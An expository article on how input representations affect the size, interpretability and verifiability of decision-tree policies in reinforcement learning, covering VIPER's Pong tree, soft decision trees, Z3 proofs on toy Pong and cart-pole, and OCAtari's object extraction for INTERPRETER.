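# Input representations for decision-tree policies: why trees need meaningful features, and what that costs in trust

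## What a decision tree needs from its inputs

A decision-tree policy chooses an agent's next action through a short series of tests. Each test compares one input with a fixed value, and the result determines the next test or the final action. Researchers who want to check what an agent will do value these policies because a person can follow any single decision from start to finish, and because software can verify a tree's properties far more easily than a neural network's. Both advantages depend on what the inputs represent. In a game, a reader can understand a test on the height of a ball but learns almost nothing from a test on the brightness of a single pixel, and a tree that can test only pixels grows far too large to read.

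Decision-tree policies belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, takes an action, and gets back a numerical reward and a new state. A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, such as one game from start to finish, and training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return. Many researchers give later rewards slightly less weight. The objective is then the expected value of the sum of γ^t · R(s_t, π(s_t)) over the time steps t, where π is the policy, R(s_t, π(s_t)) is the reward for taking action π(s_t) in state s_t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

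*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) defines a decision-tree policy as a rooted tree in which every internal node carries a true-or-false test on one feature of the state, such as s_i ≤ v, and every leaf carries an action. Each state follows exactly one path from root to leaf, and the length of the longest path is the tree's depth. The paper's example is a two-by-two grid with the goal in the bottom right. A tree of depth one solves it by moving right if the horizontal coordinate x is at most 1 and down otherwise. A reader can check this policy for all four cells in a few seconds, because there are only two inputs, which together give the agent's position.

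A test of the form s_i ≤ v is an axis-parallel split. With only such splits, the states that reach a given leaf always form a box with sides parallel to the axes on a plot with one axis per feature. An oblique split tests a weighted combination of features, w1·f1 + w2·f2 + … ≤ v, so it cuts the plot at a slant. The simplest oblique split, which tests the difference between two coordinates, is also the most useful for games.

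Researchers obtain tree policies by distillation or by direct learning. A distilled tree imitates an oracle, a neural network that has already learned to play and whose actions are treated as correct. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a prominent distillation algorithm. VIPER first fits a tree to games played by the oracle, using the oracle's action in each state as the label. The tree then plays, the oracle labels the states the tree reaches, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. After a number of such rounds, it keeps the best tree. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action can lose a lot of future reward. A distilled tree's fidelity is the share of states in which it picks the same action as its oracle. A directly learned tree has no oracle and is trained on the environment's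 reward.

However the tree is produced, a feature extractor has to turn the raw screen into the numbers the tree tests. The extractor may be hand-written code, a program that reads the game's memory, or a neural network. Its output is often an object-centric state, a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties, such as ball at (40, 62) and paddle at (80, 55). Another common approach is a concept bottleneck, which divides a model into two maps. The map g takes the raw input x to a short list of human-named quantities, the concepts c = g(x), and the map f computes the output from the concepts alone, y = f(c). If f is a decision tree and y an action, a reader can inspect f completely, while g may be anything from a ten-line script to a network with millions of weights. Reading f can't show whether the concept values are correct, because g computes them.

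### Why single pixels defeat a tree

Agents that play Atari games commonly take the last four frames as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Suppose the ball is a single lit pixel on a dark screen, and a policy only needs to know whether it is in the upper or lower half of one frame. That frame has 7,056 pixels, 3,528 in each half, and exactly one of them is lit.

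On one path through the tree, every test finds a dark pixel. If this path ends while each half still has an untested pixel, the ball could be at either of those pixels. Both screens lead to the same leaf, so its single answer is wrong for one of them. The path therefore has to test every pixel of one half, which takes 3,528 tests. That is also enough, since a ball that is not in the upper half must be in the lower. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere, such a tree runs about 2,646 tests per decision on average, compared with one if the ball's height were an input.

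Allowing a few mistakes does not make the tree much shorter. Each dark pixel rules out only one position, so a tree that stops early and guesses one half is wrong for every untested position in the other half. To be right on 95 per cent of screens, it still needs a path of 3,176 tests.

Real screens are easier than this, because sprites (the small images that represent a game's objects) cover more than one pixel. A test on any of the sixteen pixels in a four-by-four ball would detect it, so one dark pixel rules out up to sixteen positions and the count falls by a factor of roughly the sprite's area, to around 220. That is still far too many for a reader to follow. Real screens also add a difficulty, because a bright pixel may belong to the ball, a paddle, the score or a wall, and the tree needs further tests to find out which.

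### Coordinates without relations

Object coordinates save the tree from having to search for the ball, but they may not be enough. In a game like Pong, the player moves a paddle up or down to meet a ball, so the main decision depends on whether the ball's height b is greater than the paddle's height p, where each can take one of 84 values. A tree with axis-parallel splits can compare b or p with a fixed number, but it cannot directly compare b with p.

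This requires at least 167 leaves. In the 84 states where ball and paddle are level, (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, with b written first, the correct answer is "not above". Each of these states needs its own leaf. The states in a leaf form a box, so a leaf containing both (10, 10) and (30, 30) would also contain (30, 10), where the ball is well above the paddle and the leaf's answer would be wrong. The 83 states in which the ball is exactly one step higher, (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on, also need separate leaves. The correct answer there is "above", but a leaf containing both (11, 10) and (31, 30) would also contain (11, 30), where the ball is far below. No leaf can contain states from both groups because their answers differ, so the minimum is 84 + 83 = 167.

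A tree of exactly that size exists. It tests whether b is at most 1, then whether p is at most 1, then whether b is at most 2, and continues up the screen like this for up to 166 tests. A more balanced tree repeatedly halves the range of heights and decides within 14 tests, but needs 250 leaves. A reader could follow one decision of the balanced tree without much trouble, but could not see from its 250 leaves that together they mean "go to where the ball is".

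If the difference b − p is a feature, the tree needs one test and two leaves. This difference is a relational concept, a quantity that someone computes from two or more objects. An oblique split on b and p can make the same test. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that such differences were critical for matching neural oracles on Atari games.

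Approximation helps here, unlike in the pixel example. If the tree sorts the heights into seven bands of twelve, a staircase of 13 leaves gives the right answer for about 93 per cent of all combinations of b and p. The remaining errors all lie in states where ball and paddle are less than twelve steps apart, which is where a policy most needs to get the comparison right. Whether these errors ruin the return depends on the size of the paddle and the speed of the game, so we cannot tell from the leaf count alone how badly a small axis-parallel tree will play.

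### Why the training method does not matter for this limit

The two counts hold for every tree that answers the question correctly, however it was trained, so no algorithm can find a tree smaller than they allow. Distilling the tree from an oracle does not change this. A neural network may easily locate the ball in the pixels and correctly label a million screens, but distillation passes on only the labels, not the internal features the network used to compute them. The tree still has to reproduce those labels with its own tests. A tree learned directly from reward has the same tests and therefore the same limit. Only better inputs or richer tests would allow a smaller tree.

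The counts apply to locating the ball, not to scoring well. A tree that splits on pixels can still play tolerably if a policy can earn a decent return without locating the ball, or if the game's objects can appear in so few places that a few pixels are enough to locate them.

Learning a tree directly from reward is fragile even when the inputs are good. In their 2026 paper, Kohler and colleagues constructed very simple tasks for which they knew the optimal tree, and reinforcement learning consistently failed to find it. They explain the failure using a formalism by Topin and colleagues, in which choosing a test is itself an action. The agent picks a feature j and a threshold v, learns which side of v the feature lies on, and receives a fixed reward or penalty for the test. Until it acts in the game, it can use only the bounds that earlier tests established, because with the full state it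 would have no reason to build a tree. The agent therefore has to learn from partial observations, which has long been known to be hard. On tasks without this handicap, reinforcement learning did find the optimal trees. Good features make a small tree possible, but they don't make it easy to train from reward. Pixels make training harder still, because each additional feature j adds more tests to choose from.

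Distillation turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning, which has mature algorithms for growing trees. VIPER fits its trees with CART, which starts at the root, tries the available features and thresholds at each node, and keeps the split that best separates the labels. The computation grows in proportion to the number of features. A subtler problem is that chance can decide the split when each feature carries little information. In the one-pixel ball example, a test on the ball's height removes the full bit of uncertainty about which half the ball is in, while a test on a single pixel removes about 0.00014 bits. All 7,056 pixels are equally informative, and each is lit only about three times in a sample of 20,000 screens, so chance decides which one CART puts at the root.

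In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) observe that a typical node low in a tree handles a very small fraction of the training data, so the lower parts overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the tree's depth. An oracle reduces this problem somewhat because it can label as many new screens as needed, but it doesn't reduce the number of candidate splits.

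Oblique splits multiply the candidates again. If the tree can split on the difference between any two features, the number of candidates grows with the square of the number of features, and 28,224 pixels give about 398 million pairs. The 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues reports memory failures at a tiny fraction of that size, on games whose objects are described by at most 200 numbers. Many of those numbers are idle features, which never change during play, such as the horizontal positions of the two paddles in Pong. Masking them cut Seaquest, a submarine game, from 172 features to 54 and improved results substantially across the Atari games tested. A screen also has many idle pixels, in borders and backgrounds, but masking them would still leave every pixel the ball can reach, which is too many.

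### Keeping the pixels and enriching the nodes

Some researchers keep pixels as the input and change the test at each node. If a single node can test the whole screen at once, a shallow tree might be enough.

Each internal node in Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree has a bias b and a filter w, which contains one weight for each input number. The node sends an input x to the right with probability σ(β(w·x + b)), where w·x is the weighted sum of the input numbers, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharp the decision is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds one probability distribution over the possible outputs, which is the same for every input that reaches it. The designer picks the depth in advance, and gradient descent then adjusts all filters,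 biases and leaves together, with a penalty that keeps nodes from sending nearly everything down one side.

On MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton got at most 94.45 per cent of test images right with a soft tree of depth eight trained on the true labels. A convolutional neural network reached 99.21 per cent. Training the tree on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions, a method called distillation, raised its accuracy to 96.76 per cent, about halfway to the network's. On a dataset of positions from the board game Connect4, distillation raised the accuracy of a tree of the same depth from 78.63 to 80.60 per cent. The filters the trees learned could also be inspected. One node low in the MNIST tree only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responded to the two places where extra strokes turn a 3 into an 8. The root of the Connect4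 tree separated games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

On a game screen, a filter avoids the first lower bound. If each pixel in the upper half has weight +1 and each pixel in the lower half has weight −1, the sign of the sum shows which half the ball is in. One node can even compare the ball's height b with the paddle's height p, provided that the paddle never leaves its own column. If each pixel of the playing field is weighted by its height and each pixel of the paddle's column by minus its height, the sum is exactly b − p. Someone who saw this filter as a picture, shaded evenly from bottom to top with one column reversed, could probably work out what it computes.

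Filters fail to recognise a shape that can appear anywhere. For example, a horizontal bar two pixels wide and a vertical bar two pixels tall might each appear at any position on a dark screen. Two horizontal bars, one directly above the other, fill a square of four pixels, and so do two vertical bars side by side. Since a filter adds up weights, its scores for the two horizontal bars have the same total as its scores for the two vertical bars, so it cannot score both horizontal bars above a threshold and both vertical bars below it. An enemy and a bonus item of similar brightness that can move around the screen pose the same problem for a soft tree. Convolutional networks avoid this by looking for local patterns everywhere and combining the results in later layers. A soft tree would have to check one region after another, a milder form of the long search in the pixel example. Digits in MNIST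 sit in the middle of a small image, and a Connect4 board has a fixed grid, so neither dataset tests this weakness much.

Two years later, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, distilled a neural policy for the Mario AI benchmark, a test environment based on the platform game, into soft trees of a fixed depth. They inspected the filters to find out which parts of the input led to which distributions over actions, and described the result as preliminary steps. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reports that deeper trees came closer to the neural agent's performance but were harder to interpret. This trade-off would be expected if each filter can express only part of what the network computes and the tree needs more nodes to make up the rest.

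When a node tests a weighted sum of pixels, a heat map of its weights shows which regions of the screen push the decision one way or the other. This is useful, and Nowé's 2025 slides, *When RL and Control meet*, describe the benefit as showing important regions of the state. But the map doesn't show which combinations of pixels bring the sum above the threshold, and two screens that look nothing alike to a player may produce the same sum. On an 84 by 84 by 4 input, one node has 28,224 weights, and a path of eight nodes has 225,792. A reader can state what a test on the ball's height means before seeing any screen, but has to guess a filter's meaning from a picture and may guess wrong.

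Soft decision trees add a complication because each node assigns a probability to each branch instead of choosing one. Frosst and Hinton take the output from the single leaf with the highest path probability, because averaging over all leaves, although marginally more accurate, would make every filter in the tree part of every explanation. But that leaf can be on the side to which the root gives the lower probability. Suppose the root sends an input right with probability 0.6, the right branch splits evenly into two leaves, and the left branch goes almost entirely to one. The leaves on the right get 0.3 each and the one on the left gets nearly 0.4, so a reader who follows the more probable branch at each node ends up at the wrong leaf.

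Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, used richer leaves. Their oracle was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the return that will follow each available action, called the action's Q-value. They built one tree for each action. Each internal node makes an ordinary axis-parallel test on a single feature, and each leaf predicts the Q-value with a linear model, a weighted sum of all the features. The algorithm gathers a batch of the DQN's experience, adjusts the linear models by gradient descent, and splits a leaf only when the adjustment brings too little improvement.

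One of their test games was Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. They reduced each screen to 80 by 80 black-or-white pixels, which they counted as 6,400 features, and gave the tree four consecutive images. With this many features, only 20,000 recorded steps fitted into 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 150,000 for Mountain Car, a control task with two features. A competing online method took 29 minutes and 10.8 gigabytes to process ten steps, and they dropped it from the comparison. The table shows the models that learned from the DQN's recorded training experience. The error is the mean absolute difference between the model's Q-values and the network's.

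| Model on Flappy Bird pixels | Content of a leaf | Leaves | Error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | one constant | 700.3 | 0.018 | 79.13 |
| M5, regression tree | one constant | 226.1 | 0.027 | 42.14 |
| M5, model tree | linear model | 412.6 | 0.016 | 78.26 |
| Linear Model U-tree | linear model | 578.5 | 0.019 | 97.62 |

The DQN averaged 123.42. A Linear Model U-tree that learned while the finished DQN played, instead of from old records, reached 103.32, about 84 per cent of the DQN's score. The only directly learned tree in the comparison got 78.51. So pixel trees with linear leaves can play this game fairly well. This fits the earlier caveat about objects that stay in a narrow part of the screen, because the most influential pixels lay at the top left, where the bird usually is. Close imitation of the network did not guarantee a high score, since the M5 model tree matched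 its Q-values most closely and still scored well below the U-tree. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the early training records, which are full of poor moves that the batch methods fitted as carefully as the good ones.

The trees were very readable when their inputs were meaningful. On Mountain Car the tree ranked velocity above position, and on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, it ranked the pole's angle first. Liu and colleagues could extract rules, such as pushing right when the car has almost stopped on the left slope, and explain each one in terms of momentum. For Flappy Bird they extracted no rules, but marked the pixels with above-average influence on pictures of the screen and noted that most splits fell on the most recent image, which is used to locate the bird and the pipes. The method was the same in all three games and the trees were equally open to inspection,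 but highlighted pixels replaced rules when the inputs changed. The Flappy Bird tree splits on individual pixels and has 6,400 weights in each of its nearly 580 leaves, or about 3.7 million in total.

Soft trees are still in use. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains one directly as the policy for a maintenance-planning problem. After training, the method converts the soft tree into an ordinary oblique tree with hard decisions and prunes small weights, so each node sums fewer terms. This pruning is promising when a few named quantities have most of the weight in a node. A filter that has to find a ball anywhere on a screen depends on thousands of small weights together, so little can be pruned.

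*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) argues that soft trees "do not provide a high level of interpretability" and that converting them to axis-parallel trees after training loses information. The paper introduced SYMPOL, a method that instead trains axis-parallel trees directly on reward. The loss from conversion is a particular problem for pixels. A filter that adds up a whole screen has no small axis-parallel equivalent, given the count of 3,528 tests above, so the conversion has to give up either accuracy or small size.

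The survey by Saulières covers 17 works that distil an agent into a decision tree. Seven try to make the tree readable by using linear functions of the state's features, a strategy that includes both the soft trees and the linear leaves. Four change the state itself, so that the tree tests objects, sprites with their positions, or true-or-false statements about the game instead of raw features.

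## VIPER's Pong tree and its hand-made state

Bastani and colleagues changed the state before fitting a decision tree to imitate their Pong oracle. The oracle played the Atari game from the screen, but the tree received only a few numbers describing the ball and the player's paddle. With these, it matched the oracle's perfect score. The researchers cared less about reading the tree than about verifying it, which means using software to prove that a policy has a certain property in every situation a description covers.

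### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER takes its cycle of play, labelling and refitting from DAgger, an older imitation algorithm. A tree trained only on the oracle's games has no examples of the positions its own mistakes lead to, and the cycle supplies them. VIPER's main addition is to weight the states. Before CART fits each new tree, VIPER samples its training data from all the labelled states collected so far, picking each state s with probability proportional to V(s) − min_a Q(s, a). V(s) is the oracle's estimate of the return from s, and min_a Q(s, a) is its estimate of the return after the worst available action. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

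The weight is large where a wrong move can lose a lot of value. Suppose the ball is flying away from the player, and the oracle's Q-values for up, stay and down are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87. The weight is 0.03. If the ball is about to reach the paddle and the values are 0.90, 0.10 and −0.80, the weight is 1.70, so this state enters the sample about 57 times as often. The weight is always based on the worst move, even if the tree would make a different mistake. A state where up and stay are equally good but down loses the point gets a large weight, even if the tree only ever confuses up with stay. The advantage is that VIPER can compute the weights before it has a tree.

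Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example to show why agreement with the oracle is a poor target. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. Stepping down just before the left end gives a reward of T, and reaching the right end gives T − α, with α between 0 and 1. The oracle walks left and steps down at the correct point. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle in every state it meets except one but earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Selecting for fidelity would therefore pick the always-left policy, whereas a loss that measures forfeited reward, which VIPER's weights bound from above, would pick the always-right one.

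They also proved that DAgger with such a loss ends up close to the oracle, with a better bound than the original algorithm had. The proof needs a convex loss, and decision trees don't have one, so the guarantee does not extend to VIPER itself. The evidence for VIPER is experimental. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they looked for the smallest tree that reached a given average score:

| Average Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
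|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting saves a lot of nodes, but the tree still has to grow sixfold to raise its score from 20 to 21.

### Eight numbers in place of a screen

One colour frame of Pong contains 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 values in the interface that the Farama Foundation documents. Bastani and colleagues replaced the screen with the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in both directions, and the paddle's vertical position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They call this state 7-dimensional but list eight entries, and the version in the conference proceedings has the same mismatch. A neural network they trained on the same state for comparison takes seven numbers, so the tree may also have received only seven.

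The VIPER paper says only that the state was extracted from raw images. The released code's README gives a command for running the Pong example and lists an image-processing library among the requirements. That library could locate the ball, or it could just shrink frames for the oracle.

The extractor encodes a good deal of knowledge about Pong. For instance, it leaves out the opponent's paddle, which the oracle can see, so the tree gets identical inputs from two screens that differ only in the opponent's position, even if the oracle would act differently on them. The perfect score suggests that this did no harm against the game's built-in opponent. The oracle's input may also explain why the state has four numbers for the agent's own paddle. If the extractor computes velocity, acceleration and jerk by subtracting values from successive frames, they take two, three and four frames respectively.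 Together with the current height, they then carry the same information as the paddle's heights in the last four frames, which are the frames the oracle sees.

The list has no relational features. The tree gets the heights of the ball and the paddle but not their difference, so it has to build the staircase described earlier. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on a simpler problem in *MoËT*. In a square grid with exits on the left and right, the best policy goes left below the diagonal and right above it. The VIPER tree for this policy had 9 nodes on a five-by-five grid and 21 on a ten-by-ten grid, while a single oblique split was enough at every size. Some of the 769 nodes in the Pong tree probably form similar staircases, but Bastani and colleagues do not show the tree, so the number is unknown.

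A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves. A person can follow a single decision but can't grasp the whole policy, and Kohler and colleagues later criticised VIPER's trees for their size. Good inputs don't always keep a tree small. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree of 9,757 nodes to reach a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the oracle.

### Robustness on Atari Pong

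Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how Atari Pong moves from one state to the next, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They checked its robustness instead, which doesn't require such equations. A policy is ε-robust at a state if it chooses the same action in every state whose coordinates all lie within ε of the original. For a tree, the largest such ε is easy to compute. Each leaf covers a box of states, so the largest ε is the distance from the state to the nearest box with a different action.

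At five random states, ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. For comparison, the VIPER paper ran Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, on a network that played from the same kind of state. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It located the boundary only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

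The speed advantage is clear, but the robustness result is narrower than the abstract's phrase "provably robust" suggests. Five states are a tiny sample of a match, and Bastani and colleagues set no minimum for ε and give no unit for it. If positions are in pixels, the lowest ε means an error slightly above half a pixel can change the action. The same ε applies to positions and to jerk, although an error of 0.5 may be trivial in one and large in the other.

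### Correctness on toy Pong

For a full proof, the VIPER paper uses a simpler game called toy Pong. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player's paddle slides along the bottom of a 30-by-20 screen. The state consists of five numbers that give the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. A neural network learned to survive for the maximum of 250 steps, and VIPER distilled it into a 31-node tree that also played perfectly in testing.

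The tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to the next flight. Within each leaf's box the action is fixed, and the ball and paddle move according to linear equations, so 40 steps of play can be written as one formula made of linear inequalities. Z3, a program that checks whether such formulas have a solution, then searches for a starting state from which the ball does not return. If it finds none, the tree is correct for every allowed start, including those that no test game has tried.

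Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. Testing, in which the tree played perfectly, had not revealed this. Bastani and colleagues found a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. When they ran the verifier again, it found no more counterexamples. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also fixed the problem. Each check took under five seconds. The oracle did not lose from that start, but they could not tell whether it loses from others.

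This is the paper's best argument for tree policies, since a person could find the fault, understand it and fix it with a single node. The longer paddle is a stranger repair because it changes the game instead of the policy. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, asked why anyone would prefer the longer paddle.

The published formula also contains an error, which another reviewer noticed. It joins the movement rules for the different regions of the state space with "or" instead of "and". Each rule has the form "if the state is in this region, the next state is this", so a state outside a region satisfies that region's rule automatically, and the joined formula is always true. An independent reproduction on the Safe RL Team website confirmed that the check needs "and". The error probably didn't affect the result. With the printed formula, nothing would constrain the ball's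 movement, and Z3 would report a counterexample for any tree. Since Z3 found none after the repairs, Bastani and colleagues' code must have differed from the printed formula.

The reproduction also shows how much the proof depends on the hand-written game. The paper does not give the paddle's speed. The reproduction's writer first assumed a speed of 1, found that no policy could catch every ball, and calculated that the speed had to be at least 1.5. With that change, a larger tree passed the check in about 38 seconds. The proof that the tree never loses covers only this tree, paddle and speed, so a different speed requires a new proof.

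### Stability on cart-pole

The cart-pole balancing task has four inputs: the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward while moving the cart to the right. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

Stability is a stronger property. It requires the system to settle at its target from any nearby start. Neither the neural oracle nor the tree distilled from it was stable, although both earned the maximum reward. Bastani and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a classical controller computed from the equations of motion and distilled that into a tree with one test and a linear function in each leaf. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved this tree stable from every start within 0.03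 of the target in each of the four coordinates. The calculation took 3.9 seconds. In ten minutes, a method that searches the states exhaustively verified a region about 10^-15 times as large.

### Whether the symbolic state is a fair assumption

All these proofs start from the numbers the tree receives. In toy Pong and cart-pole, those numbers are the true values from the simulator, so the proofs cover the whole simulated controller. On Atari Pong, the controller also includes the code that turns frames into coordinates. The robustness result covers only the tree, so it doesn't rule out errors in that code, such as mistaking a digit of the score for the ball and giving the tree the wrong position.

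Robustness gives some protection. If the extractor is off by at most ε in every coordinate, the tree at that state takes the same action as it would on the true values. This guarantee covers a position that is off by a fraction of a pixel, but not a misidentified object, whose position may be off by half the screen.

Bastani and colleagues defend the symbolic state in their second footnote as a reasonable restriction for safety-critical systems, and add that most verification tasks need a model of the dynamics on a symbolic state anyway. They are right that proofs of correctness and stability need such a model. Proving that a ball never passes a paddle requires equations for the ball, and nobody can write such equations for 100,800 colour values. However, the controller still has to get its symbolic values from somewhere when it runs, and the proof carries over only if those values are accurate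 enough.

Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on the system, and the paper's own examples vary widely. A walking robot has sensors that measure each joint angle directly, with small errors that engineers can bound. Its speed over the ground is harder to determine because the robot has to estimate it from several sensors. Air traffic control also comes close to the assumption, since aircraft report their altitude and position and radar provides a check. A self-driving car can measure its own speed, but it detects pedestrians and other vehicles with cameras and similar sensors, usually through a neural network. A test on the distance to the nearest pedestrian is easy to read, but that distance leaves out any pedestrian the network misses. People also don't move according to known equations, so the other half of the defence does not hold either.

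Atari Pong resembles the car more than the robot, because its coordinates come from images and the equations for its dynamics were unavailable. The footnote therefore applies well to cart-pole but poorly to Pong, the paper's most prominent example. According to a third footnote, dynamics are available for most real-world robots, including the humanoid walking robot ATLAS. Two of the NIPS reviewers were not convinced that such models would be available in other domains, and the writer of the reproduction called the need for exact, piecewise linear dynamics a very strong assumption.

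### Later uses of the benchmark

Vasic and colleagues reused the Pong benchmark with the same pretrained oracle. MoËT, their alternative to VIPER, uses oblique boundaries to decide which of several small trees chooses the action. Both methods reached 21 points, and MoËT agreed with the oracle more often. VIPER's trees improved up to a depth of 30, whereas Bastani and colleagues had capped depth at 16. Vasic and colleagues do not state which inputs their Pong trees received, so the two depths may not be comparable.

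*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to several agents that act together. Each agent receives a short vector of features from the start, so there is no need to extract them. To keep the trees readable, the paper capped their depth at six, which allows at most 127 nodes. In Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20, one point less than Bastani and colleagues' larger tree.

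## Tree programs on object coordinates read from Atari's memory

Bastani and colleagues wrote an extractor for one game. In *OCAtari* (2023), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues released extractors for more than 40 Atari games, which work mostly by reading object positions from the console's memory and can replace the usual research interface. Researchers could then test how well a small decision tree plays many games when given good object coordinates. Kohler and colleagues did this in 2024 with a distillation method called INTERPRETER. Their trees played well only after the method added the differences between coordinates to the inputs.

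### How OCAtari finds the objects

An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold information about the objects in the game. The emulator that researchers use lets other programs read these bytes, and OCAtari's RAM Extraction Method, or REM, turns them into a list of objects. Each entry has a category such as "ball", a horizontal and vertical position, a width and height, and a colour. Some entries also include properties such as the direction the player faces in Skiing or the level of an oxygen bar. Users can filter out the score and other status displays.

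The bytes need decoding because each game stores positions in its own way. In River Raid, REM adds an offset to the player's stored position and rebuilds other positions from a grid point and a distance from that point. In Kangaroo, memory holds the player's height as a category instead of a coordinate. To work out what each byte meant, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random agents and trained DQN agents play each game while a second program tracked the objects on the screen. They then looked for correlations between the objects' properties and each of the 128 bytes, and also changed single bytes to see how the picture changed.

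The second program, the Vision Extraction Method (VEM), uses only the image. It searches the frame for the fixed colours of each object and applies rules about where the object can be. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is the same orange as the score, but the paddle always stays between the white lines, so VEM can tell them apart by position. VEM misses objects that aren't visible in the frame, such as a ghost that has blinked off or an object hidden behind another, while REM can still follow both. REM is also about 50 times faster on average, because VEM has to filter the image once for each category of object.

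Neither method lists scenery. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small elements the agent can interact with, and the memory holds no description of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. They point out that the maze never changes, so an agent could learn it. A neural network might learn it easily, but a tree would have to represent the maze as many boxes in the player's coordinates.

### How accurate the object list is

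To check REM, Delfosse and colleagues compared it with VEM over 500 frames per game and agent. They counted an object as found if the two methods placed its centre within five pixels of each other. Precision is the share of REM's objects that VEM also found, recall is the share of VEM's objects that REM also listed, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives percentages for games played by trained DQN agents.

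| Game | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 94.3 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Tennis | 93.9 | 98.7 | 96.2 |
| Seaquest | 91.5 | 81.3 | 86.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 72.1 | 99.3 | 83.6 |
| Gopher | 98.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Mean over all games | 88.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 |

Low precision often reflects an advantage of REM. In Ms. Pac-Man, REM lists ghosts that have blinked off, which VEM cannot confirm. The low recall in Gopher is more worrying, because REM missed more than half of the objects that VEM found. The same team also wrote both programs and used VEM to decode the memory, so a mistake that both share would not lower the score. The five-pixel tolerance is generous, since a much smaller error may change the action of a tree like VIPER's.

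Still, REM was far more accurate than the neural networks of the time. On seven games, it had an average F1 score of 93.9, against 77.3 for SPOC and 31.5 for SPACE, two networks that learn to find objects without labels. Researchers often call object positions read from memory ground-truth objects, and for most of these games that is nearly correct. Kohler and colleagues took INTERPRETER's inputs from REM to save computation, saying that its accuracy is similar to that of other extraction methods, including SPACE. The OCAtari figures contradict this, since SPACE scored 10.7 on Pong and REM scored 94.3. INTERPRETER's results therefore show how trees play with nearly perfect coordinates, and a tree that gets its coordinates from a learned detector could do much worse.

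This is also why OCAtari is a research tool and not a component people could use elsewhere. It lets researchers study the decision rule on its own, since a bad score is unlikely to come from a missed ball. But a street camera has no memory that lists the pedestrians, and even in Atari, someone has to decode each new game by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) similarly criticizes object-centric agents in general for needing a different representation for each task. Delfosse and colleagues suggest training the decision-making part on REM's output and later adapting it to a neural extractor, which would postpone the detection problem without solving it.

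They also tested whether the list contains enough information to play. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train small neural networks on the horizontal and vertical positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. On eight games, these agents did at least as well as agents trained on pixels. So if a tree fails on the same coordinates in one of these games, missing information is probably not the reason.

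### How INTERPRETER builds a program

INTERPRETER starts from a trained oracle and first removes the idle features, such as the coordinates of the ladders in Kangaroo. The tree loses nothing if these features really are constant, because a constant can always become part of a threshold. If a paddle always stands at horizontal position 140, testing whether the ball's position minus the paddle's is at most −20 is the same as testing whether the ball's position is at most 120. The risk is that a feature may be constant only in the recorded games. If a later level moved the ladders, the tree would have no input that reflected the change.

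Next, INTERPRETER adds the difference between every two remaining features. For p features, Kohler and colleagues put the total at p(p + 1), the original features plus p² differences. A tree can make the same tests with x − y as with y − x, so their algorithm keeps only one of each pair, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 features. The object list includes both the current and previous positions of each object, so the differences include speeds as well as distances between objects. For example, the player's horizontal position minus its previous horizontal position is its horizontal speed.

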